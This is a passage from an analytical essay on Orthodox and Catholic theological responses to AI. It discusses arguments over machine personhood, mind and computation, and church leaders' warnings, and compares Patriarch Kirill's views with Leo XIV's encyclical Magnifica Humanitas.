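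Ladas draws on this tradition when he defines personhood as the mode of existence of "an ensouled, embodied being" whom God creates in his image and calls to communion. AI systems are artefacts, and Ladas holds that they have no soul, that God did not call them into existence by a personal act, and that they cannot receive uncreated grace, the divine life that people share in through theosis. He concludes that talk of "AI persons" can only be metaphorical or legal.

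His point about the body fails as a general rule. Orthodox Christians believe in angels, whom John of Damascus described as intelligent beings with free will and no bodies. God the Father is also a person without a body. A body may be essential to being human, and the belief that God took human flesh in Christ gives the human body a dignity that a robot's casing lacks. This shows that a machine is not human, which few people dispute, but it does not rule out that a machine could be a person of some other kind.

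Doxastakis relies more on freedom, writing that AI "operates within deterministic parameters". Many language models pick each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers, but a random choice is no freer than a fixed one. The harder problem for this argument is that human brains may also follow physical laws. A theologian who believes that people are free even so has to explain why physical causes exclude freedom in a computer but not in a brain. The usual Orthodox answer is the soul, and Kirill's claim that will is a human advantage over AI depends on it too.

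The case against machine personhood therefore depends mainly on the argument from theosis. According to Orthodoxy in America, the theologian Eve Tibbs told an Orthodox conference on AI in 2025 that the technology does not "pray, fast, or repent" and cannot love or hunger for God. Tibbs was explaining why only a human being can paint an icon, and the contrast suits that purpose. As a test of personhood, though, it would exclude the many people who never pray or fast. Ladas has the same difficulty when he argues that a future AI whose behaviour was indistinguishable from a human being's would still lack the "sacramental and ecclesial dimensions" of personhood. An unbaptised atheist has no sacramental life either, so Ladas needs to say that God calls the atheist, but not the machine, to that life.

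The computing pioneer Alan Turing anticipated this claim in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). To the objection that God gives souls only to human beings, he replied that it limited God's power. He thought that people who build thinking machines would no more usurp God's role than parents do when they have a child, since both provide homes for souls that God creates. An Orthodox theologian can grant that God could give a machine a soul and still ask for a reason to believe that he does. Scripture and tradition promise theosis to human beings and do not mention machines. That gives a believer good reason not to treat a chatbot as a candidate for baptism, but it does not prove that God could never call a chatbot to theosis.

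### Human-level AI and the image of God

Marius Dorobantu, who teaches theology and artificial intelligence at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, treats the question as less settled. Dorobantu's *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes how theologians retreated from identifying the image of God with a special faculty, such as reason, because evolutionary and cognitive science had made human faculties look less special. Many now locate the image in the task of ruling the world on God's behalf, or in people's relationships with God and each other. Dorobantu warns that human-level AI could seriously challenge these readings too. A machine that managed farms and rivers better than people do would have some claim to be carrying out the task of ruling the world.

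The older reading is already harder to defend. Theo-Puzzles' *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?* notes that recognising faces, summarising texts and playing chess once seemed to require human reason, and that programmers have now enabled machines to do all three. One could respond that these tasks were always mechanical and that subjective experience is what counts. This is reasonable if theologians say in advance what they mean by experience, but if they redefine human uniqueness after each new success, the definition is no longer informative about human beings.

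In another paper, *Human-Level, but Non-Humanlike*, Dorobantu takes the tasks that AI found hard as a clue that relationships are the key to human distinctiveness. A strong AI might then match human intelligence while being very unlike a human being. Evidence of this kind dates quickly, because systems learn to do what they once could not. Even without that evidence, the suggestion that a machine could be intelligent and alien helps separate two questions that Ladas and Doxastakis tend to treat as one: whether a machine could be a person, and whether it could be a person like us.

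Ryan Haecker went further, arguing as a doctoral student at Cambridge that machines may be made in the image of God. Such openness is rare among Orthodox writers. Ladas cites Dorobantu's work, but only to support a cautiously positive use of AI. The Australian Institute for Orthodox Christian Studies recorded a conversation with Dorobantu, which ISCAST, a Christian science network, published.

### Mind and computation

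David Bentley Hart, an American Orthodox philosopher and theologian, argues that no computer has a mind, however well it performs. In his *All Things Are Full of Gods* (2024), a dialogue among Greek gods, the craftsman Hephaistos argues that mechanism produces mind, and Psyche, whose name means "soul", leads the case against him. In Hart's view, a computer contains only physical events, such as changes in voltage, which stand for numbers or words only because programmers and users have given them that meaning. He concludes that computation cannot explain how minds exist, because it already depends on minds to interpret it.

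This reasoning has an ancient precedent. In another dialogue, *On the Soul and the Resurrection*, Gregory of Nyssa raises the example of machines that imitate movement and musical sound, though nobody supposes they think. His sister Macrina replies that such devices are evidence of the inventor's mind, since metal and water would never have arranged themselves that way. Doxastakis similarly calls AI's apparent autonomy derivative, a reflection of human programming and intention.

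Macrina's reply works well for a water organ but is less conclusive for a system that arrives at answers its makers did not know. In any case, being designed by someone else does not rule out having a mind of one's own. Christians believe that God designed human beings, and they do not conclude that human thoughts are only reflections of God's.

The philosopher David Chalmers, who like Hart denies that physics alone can explain conscious experience, has offered a reply that does not depend on materialism. In a 1995 paper he imagined surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes. If the wholly artificial brain has no experience, experience either vanished when a single neuron was replaced or faded gradually while the person went on sincerely describing bright colours and sharp pains.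 Chalmers found both possibilities hard to believe and concluded that experience depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. A defender of machine minds can answer Hart's point about meaning by arguing that the chips affect one another whether or not anybody interprets them.

Hart could deny that such chips are possible. If the mind directs the brain as a whole, then no device that only reacts to its neighbours could do a neuron's work, and the patient's behaviour would break down at some point. The disagreement is then partly factual, because the two sides expect different results from an experiment that nobody can yet perform. Chalmers's argument also does not show that today's chatbots have experiences, because they do not copy a brain's organisation.

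Ladas argues instead from the Greek word *nous*, usually translated "mind" or "intellect". He writes that the Fathers used it to mean the human capacity to know God and commune with him, not logical processing. An essay in the Greek newspaper To Vima similarly complains that a machine looks like a rival only to people who already think of the mind as a system for processing information. On this view, Orthodox teaching would be unaffected even if a computer outdid every living mathematician. The argument is secure in this way because it allows that machines can do ordinary reasoning, but for the same reason a court or a hospital cannot use it to determine which decisions a human being has to make.

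### The harm of treating a machine as someone

Vakhtang Kipshidze is deputy head of the Moscow Patriarchate's department for relations with society and the media, and secretary of the Inter-Council Presence commission that oversees Bishop Feoktist's working group on AI. On 7 July 2026 he told the radio station Govorit Moskva that the danger lay in associating a machine with a human person. He said the church sees no threat in principle as long as people treat the technology as a tool and use it responsibly and ethically. But if AI takes a person's place in society and in relationships, he sees "the degradation of human society" and of those who raise technology to the level of a subject. He said some people already worshipped AI as a quasi-religious superior mind.

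Kipshidze named no case, but one that would fit is Way of the Future, a church that the American engineer Anthony Levandowski founded in 2015 to promote a deity based on AI and closed several years later. It never had many followers. Doxastakis cites the philosopher Neil McArthur's suggestion that devotion to AI could develop its own rituals and moral codes, but calls such predictions speculative. The more common worry is about everyday behaviour. Doxastakis writes that as people personify machines, they also get used to judging themselves and others by efficiency, productivity and data.

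Metropolitan Kliment of Kaluga, who chairs the commission on which Kipshidze serves, also considers it categorically unacceptable to declare AI a moral subject or a person. OrthoChristian's *Orthodox Attitude Toward AI* (2025) reports this view and his wish for an agreed vocabulary for discussing the ethics of technology. He and Professor Alexander Ilyinsky wrote *Between Code and Conscience*, a book on AI and the human being for general readers. According to Radonezh, everyone at the commission's June meeting received a copy as a contribution to its work on AI.

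A rule about what people may declare governs human conduct. Parliaments already treat companies as legal persons so that they can own property and appear in court, and nobody takes this to mean that a company has a soul. Ladas allows for "AI persons" in this legal sense, whereas the reported wording of Kliment's objection seems to forbid them. One practical reason to agree with Kliment is that a manufacturer might try to blame a fatal error on a program that has no money and cannot go to prison.

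None of this shows what machines are. The biblical attack on idols has the same structure. Psalm 115 mocks statues that have mouths and cannot speak, and warns that those who make them will become like them. The warning is about the worshippers, and the psalmist has a separate reason for thinking the statues lifeless. Kipshidze also needs a separate reason, because treating a machine as a person is degrading only if it is not one. If it were a person, the people who used it as a tool would be the ones at fault. A more modest version of his argument avoids this objection. Someone who gives up friends for a chatbot loses human company whatever the chatbot is, and researchers could measure that loss without settling any question about souls.

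### Why a denial of personhood does not settle the danger

The robot scenario in Kirill's November speech does not require the machine to be a person. A virus is not a person, and it can still kill millions of people. Conversely, a machine that was a person might be kind and not very capable.

Some Orthodox authors nevertheless take comfort in denying that a machine can be a person. Doxastakis grants that the fear of machines surpassing or replacing people is "not unfounded", but traces it to "a misapprehension of what personhood truly is". A correct idea of personhood might reassure someone who fears losing a special place in creation, but not someone who fears an autonomous weapon. Kipshidze's reassurance is similarly limited, since it covers AI as a tool under human control, and the scientists Kirill cited worry that AI will not stay under human control.

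Arguing that AI is dangerous because it is not a person requires a further premise. Kipshidze's is that people will mistake the machine for a person and give it trust or devotion that belongs elsewhere. Ladas warns that AI-generated sermons and prayers lack the "ascetic struggle, discernment, and accountability" that normally stand behind a pastor's words. The same reasoning would support the Christmas Readings' rule against letting AI decide a person's fate, because a human judge, unlike a machine, can feel remorse and answer for a mistake.

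A Russian article, *The orthodox theology of personhood and problems of artificial intelligence*, starts from theosis. If people are called to become like God, whatever weakens their will seriously harms them, even when it makes life easier. The article lists dangers including a growing desire for comfort and power, early dementia and totalitarianism. Theology can explain why a weaker will would matter, but only medical and social research can establish that AI causes dementia or helps dictators.

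These further premises concern facts and predictions, so Orthodox writers can disagree about them without disagreeing about the human person. *Contemporary Orthodox Views of Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence in Online Resources* (Nicolaidis and Costache, 2026) surveys attitudes from before 2024 and finds both moderate, well-informed opinions and "apocalyptic" ones that spread confusion and panic. Yannis Papakonstantinou, a senior engineer at Google Cloud, expects that AI may one day think and act beyond human comprehension. He is still hopeful, and according to Orthodoxy in America, he believes the church is uniquely prepared to guide such a world.

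## Other Orthodox churches and the Catholic Church compared with Moscow

Most Orthodox patriarchs who have spoken about AI are calmer than Kirill. Ecumenical Patriarch Bartholomew often discusses AI and usually names the benefits first. In January 2025 he saw "immense potential for positive transformation" in environmental protection, education and healthcare, then listed invasions of privacy, rising inequality and damage to institutions as risks. The quotation comes from *Ecumenical Patriarch Bartholomew on AI* (Orthodox Times, 2026), an article by the Archons, a lay order that supports the Patriarchate.

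The Archons call him a global pioneer in exploring what AI means for spiritual life. But the earliest statement they quote dates from December 2024, almost five years after the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft and IBM. He had already criticized technology in general in a 2018 speech in Istanbul, which Nicolaidis and Costache quote at length. He said that technology had stopped being humanity's servant and become an "all-powerful goddess" who demands complete submission.

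Bartholomew can sound alarmed too. In Athens in May 2025, he spoke of "the impending robotocracy", according to Newsday. The word suggests rule by machines, close to the fear Kirill described eighteen months later. In response, Bartholomew affirmed that nothing is more sacred than the human being and called for education that supports people's spiritual nature.

On 29 September 2025, Ecumenical Patriarch Bartholomew opened a conference on theology and technology in Thessaloniki. According to Orthodox Times' *Ecumenical Patriarch* (2025), he said no prudent person could deny the benefits of science and technology, though neither could overcome injustice or death. He also criticised a defensive attitude to culture, "as if all the developments of the age were directed against" the church, and traced religious fundamentalism to fear and insecurity. He named nobody, but the description fits the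 barcode protesters of 2000 better than it fits Kirill, who had told his own Supreme Church Council three months earlier that irrational fear of the future was foreign to church tradition.

Bartholomew also expects legislators to act. In a statement in the Archons of the Ecumenical Patriarchate's *Technology and AI*, he called AI "significant, promising, and multidimensional" and trusted "all the relevant institutions" to provide an ethical and legal framework, without specifying what it should contain.

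### Church documents and the message from Georgia

Bartholomew's position has a basis in texts that Orthodox bishops had already approved at the Holy and Great Council in Crete in 2016. The bishops described scientific research as a gift from God and warned that some of its uses were dangerous. Nicolaidis and Costache add that the bishops called it "arbitrary and improper" to identify the church with conservatism. Four churches, including those of Russia and Georgia, stayed away, so the council's texts have little authority in Moscow.

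In 2017 Bartholomew commissioned a group of experts to write a fuller statement on social questions, which the Ecumenical Patriarchate released in 2020. Orthodoxia News Agency published the English text as *For the Life of the World*. *For the Life of the World* begins from the belief that God made people in his image for "free and conscious communion" with him. According to Nicolaidis and Costache, it opposes technophobia and welcomes digital tools in pastoral work, but warns that digital communication can cause addiction, isolation, anxiety and violence. It offers guidelines rather than rulings and was written before chatbots were widely used. Its advice about isolation applies easily to a chatbot that replaces friends, but helps little with a system that might escape human control.

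The late Ilia II of Georgia sent the Thessaloniki conference a darker message. He had led his church since 1977 and was one of the country's most influential figures when he died in March 2026, according to AP's *Georgian Orthodox Patriarch Ilia II, hailed as an epochal figure, dies* (2026). Ilia began with the benefits of new technology, including distance learning and access to medical and psychological help. He then warned that AI's dangers could reduce the world to "chaos" and bring about grave sins "previously unknown". These quotations are from the Georgian broadcaster 1TV's *Patriarch Ilia II*. UOJ's *Georgian Patriarch*, which relied on another news outlet, has "abyss" instead of "chaos". Ilia did not say what the new sins would be. He noted that people were already trying to build protective mechanisms and asked whether these would work.

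Editors presented Ilia's message so differently that readers could think he was either predicting disaster or welcoming the technology. UOJ's headline was about an abyss of unprecedented sins, while 1TV's was about Orthodox teaching guiding humanity to a safe future through technology and science. Efthymiou (2025), in *Journal Theology Conference*, reported the session at which a Georgian metropolitan read the message aloud, but left out the sentence about chaos and sin.

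The other patriarchs' messages were milder. Daniel of Romania called technology a gift from God that becomes a problem when it seeks to replace people, as Iftimiu reports in *Patriarch Daniel*. Daniel of Bulgaria mainly worried that AI might create the illusion that it could replace prayer and ascetic struggle, according to UOJ's *Patriarch of Bulgaria*.

Isidoros Katsos, an archimandrite who teaches at the University of Athens, argued at the conference that AI is a picture of humanity, learned from human texts, so people who fear it are really afraid of their own mistakes. He meant this to reassure people, but a powerful system that has learned human faults can do great harm with them. Katsos also said that such models only reproduce chess moves that people have made. This isn't true of AI in general. In 2017 the program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games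 to copy.

### Alarm outside the hierarchy

Apocalyptic language is easier to find among Orthodox writers who do not speak for a church. In their survey of websites, Nicolaidis and Costache quote a Romanian author who says "all the antichrists" are paving the way for AI. An anonymous writer described a priest's conversation with ChatGPT and concluded that AI might be the beast of the Apocalypse. When the Archdiocese of Athens sponsored a symposium on AI in healthcare, a critic accused the archbishop of preparing to surrender to the "New Age". The survey covers material in English, Greek and Romanian, and cannot measure how many believers share these views.

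The English writer Paul Kingsnorth, who joined the Romanian Orthodox Church in 2021, makes a more considered case in *Against the Machine* (2025). He treats AI as the latest product of a civilisation that cuts people off from place, tradition and God, and he takes seriously the possibility that a demonic power is at work in it. He recommends refusing technology, or at least setting strict personal limits on it.

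### The Catholic documents

In January 2025, under Pope Francis, two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on AI. Its central claim is that AI is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. Engineers judge a system by whether it gives the right response, regardless of how it does so. The Vatican holds that human intelligence belongs to a whole person, with a body, relationships and a desire for truth, so a machine can perform tasks but cannot think. The note relies on a medieval distinction between *ratio*, which is step-by-step reasoning, and *intellectus*, a direct grasp of the truth. *Intellectus* has much the same role in this argument as *nous* has in Ladas's Orthodox one.

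The Vatican regards the ability to invent as a gift from God but does not conclude that every invention is good. It says people can direct AI to "positive or negative ends", and that AI has an "ambivalent nature" in the economy. It welcomes AI's help with diagnosis, teaching and disaster warnings, but insists that humans must decide patients' treatment and opposes using people's past behaviour to deny them opportunities. It also warns that surveillance can be used to control believers' lives and how they express their faith, a concern close to the Russian bishops' in 2013. The Vatican admits that people may become less able to make models serve human purposes as the models learn more independently.

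Francis's successor, Leo XIV, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a papal letter that ranks well above a departmental note. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial workers, and presented it himself ten days later. At the presentation, Cardinal Michael Czerny called AI one of the great accomplishments of human ingenuity and said humanity could rightly be proud of the work behind it (*Address by His Eminence Cardinal Michael Czerny*, 2026).

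Leo XIV was more sombre in *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026). He said he wrote the encyclical after listening to engineers whose work could relieve "immense suffering", but he had also heard about weapons that are practically beyond human control and algorithms that use prejudiced data to deny people healthcare and jobs. He concluded that AI must be "disarmed", a word he admitted was strong. He meant freeing it from the aims that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death", and he compared this with the church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament. He said people also had to build, and took as his model the prophet Nehemiah, who brought discouraged people together to rebuild the walls of Jerusalem.

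Speaking to a network of Catholic legislators on 21 August 2026, Leo called for robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users and politicians who accept their responsibility (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). This list repeats paragraph 106 of the encyclical. He also warned that poorer countries could come to depend on richer ones for AI, which he called a kind of economic colonialism.

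### Alarm in Moscow, ambivalence in Rome?

Moscow and Rome hardly differ on whether AI is good in itself. Kirill said that it can do good and harm, and in 2024 he called technical progress a possible blessing. Rome is warmer about the achievement, and Kirill has expressed nothing like Czerny's pride in it, but neither church approves of AI regardless of its use. The Russian Church's social doctrine of 2000, as OrthoChristian notes, includes the principle that technology must serve people and not subjugate them, which any pope could accept.

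Both leaders offer reassurance as well as warnings. Kirill told Christians not to despair, and Leo said, "Let's not fear artificial intelligence". Both also compared AI to nuclear technology to convey the scale of the danger.

Kirill and Leo differ more over the end times. Kirill said that the fulfilment of the prophecies of the Apocalypse seems close, and Leo has made no such claim about AI. But Catholic writing on AI does use some apocalyptic imagery. Towards the end of *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican observes that AI, unlike the mute idols of Psalm 115, can speak or seem to, and cites Revelation 13:15, the verse about the speaking image of the beast. When Leo presented his encyclical, he urged vigilance by quoting Paul's advice to "keep awake" from 1 Thessalonians 5, a passage about the day of the Lord coming like a thief in the night.

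The American investor Peter Thiel draws the opposite lesson from the same chapter. Paul writes that sudden destruction will come when people are saying "peace and safety", and Thiel takes that phrase as the Antichrist's slogan. In lectures in 2025 he argued that the Antichrist could win power by promising to protect people from dangers such as AI, and that those who want to slow technology down are preparing the way. In 2019 Kirill used the Antichrist to argue against a single centre of digital control. Both men fear a world ruler, but Kirill expected him to use the technology, while Thiel expects him to restrict it. Because the Antichrist can be used to support opposite policies, a church that invokes him still has to argue for its own.

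Kirill and Leo also differ on the main danger. In November Kirill was most worried about people who give up their will, and about machines that might then find people superfluous. Leo worries most about what people do to each other with AI, for example as armies, employers, platforms or rich countries. Workers and the poor are central to his account but have no comparable place in the reports of Kirill's speech. Kirill's 2019 fear of a human ruler was closer to Leo's view. Leo also shares Kirill's concern for character. He said peace is at risk when technology weakens people's critical sense, and in January 2026 he called the challenge of AI "not technological, but anthropological", according to USCCB's *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says*.

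Moscow and Rome disagree most clearly about the remedy, although both appeal to faith and law. Kirill has asked the state to control neural networks strictly, and the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* quotes Francis's call for "a change of humanity" as well as technical solutions. But Leo wants oversight to be independent, to stop any "single ideology or interest" from deciding which values developers build into AI. This requirement would count against a Russian model trained only on approved texts, and against an American one that carried its makers' politics. Feoktist's proposal that state and church regulate AI together would not meet it if church and state shared an ideology. Leo also gives no nation a special mission to tame AI, and has said that rich and poor countries could build a good future only together.

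Rome has dealt with AI companies more openly. At the presentation, Leo thanked Chris Olah, a researcher and co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, for coming and accepted his invitation "to walk together". Such meetings let the church question people who build the systems, but they also lend a company some of the pope's prestige, and a church that values its access may become slower to criticise. In Moscow, Kirill cited alarmed scientists, and the Synod has now told its commission to consult businesses. One of Russia's leading AI developers, Sber, is a state-controlled bank, so in some of those consultations the church will again be dealing with the government.

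Comparing an encyclical with a speech also makes the contrast look larger than it is. Kirill was addressing a political forum on a national theme, with television cameras present. The Russian bishops' 2013 document on personal data, which demands consent and an alternative, is more like an encyclical. Its tone is much closer to Leo's, and the tone of Bartholomew's statements is closer still. The difference in tone is therefore partly between Kirill and other Orthodox leaders, not only between the Orthodox and Catholic churches.

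### Moscow's criticisms of the encyclical

Russian scholars and clergy discussed *Magnifica Humanitas* at the Moscow seminar of 10 June 2026, sixteen days after Leo presented it. Archpriest Vladimir Shmaly, who chaired the discussion, summarised its five chapters and highlighted Leo's claim that AI, as a statistical model, has no consciousness, emotions or moral freedom. The speakers included Alexander Volkov, secretary of the church's working group on AI, and the deputy head of the church's department for external relations, so the discussion could influence the Russian document. Radonezh printed the organisers' account, which includes three criticisms without attributing them to particular speakers.

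The participants first objected that Leo offers no concrete mechanisms for regulating AI. This is partly right, because he calls for legal frameworks and independent oversight but leaves legislators to decide which body inspects a model, what it may demand and what happens when a company refuses. Leo acknowledges that the church does "not possess technical answers". He has still gone further than the World Russian People's Council, whose members called for international measures in November without saying that anyone independent should oversee them. If the Russian drafters take their own criticism seriously, they will have to be more specific than both Leo and the council.

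The second criticism was that the encyclical is ambiguous about the limits of human nature. This is unlikely to refer to the line between people and machines, since Shmaly's summary shows Leo drawing that line firmly. The criticism is stronger if the participants were thinking of implants or genetic changes to the human body, where it is hard to say when treatment becomes an attempt to replace human nature. Orthodox theology complicates the question, because theosis means that people are called beyond their natural limits. Christodoulos Flordellis, a retired professor at the University of Patras, told the Thessaloniki conference that human nature is incomplete because it is meant to share in something beyond itself, according to Efthymiou. A Russian document would have to explain why union with God fulfils human nature while a machine implant might damage it.

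The participants also saw a danger in making rational deduction absolute at the expense of spiritual experience. This is their weakest objection, because Catholic teaching on AI does not reduce wisdom to deduction, though a critic could still find the encyclical's reasoning too abstract. Leo told his audience that the encyclical grew out of listening to engineers, parents and officials, and he explained his call to build by recalling floods he had seen as a missionary in Peru. The Vatican had already written in *Antiqua et Nova* that intelligence has a contemplative side and that people learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset in ways no device can match. Dean Kalimniou, writing in The Greek Herald, did not raise this objection and praised Leo for beginning with humanity when most discussions of AI begin with machines.

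The participants wanted the Russian Church's own document to avoid "blind copying of Western models" and include dialogue with technology companies and universities. They hoped it would form the church's position and not just react to outside challenges. They also discussed Russian pastoral concerns, such as young people who trust algorithms where they might once have turned to a spiritual authority.

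The warning about Western models does not settle how much the drafters may borrow from them. Independent oversight does not depend on any specifically Catholic doctrine, and a Russian bishop could support it on the grounds the Synod gave in 2020, when it asked for public control of automated decisions. Bartholomew gave the Thessaloniki conference an older precedent for borrowing. He said the bishops at Nicaea in 325 took terms from Greek philosophy into the Creed and were not afraid that these would trap their doctrine in a foreign way of thinking.
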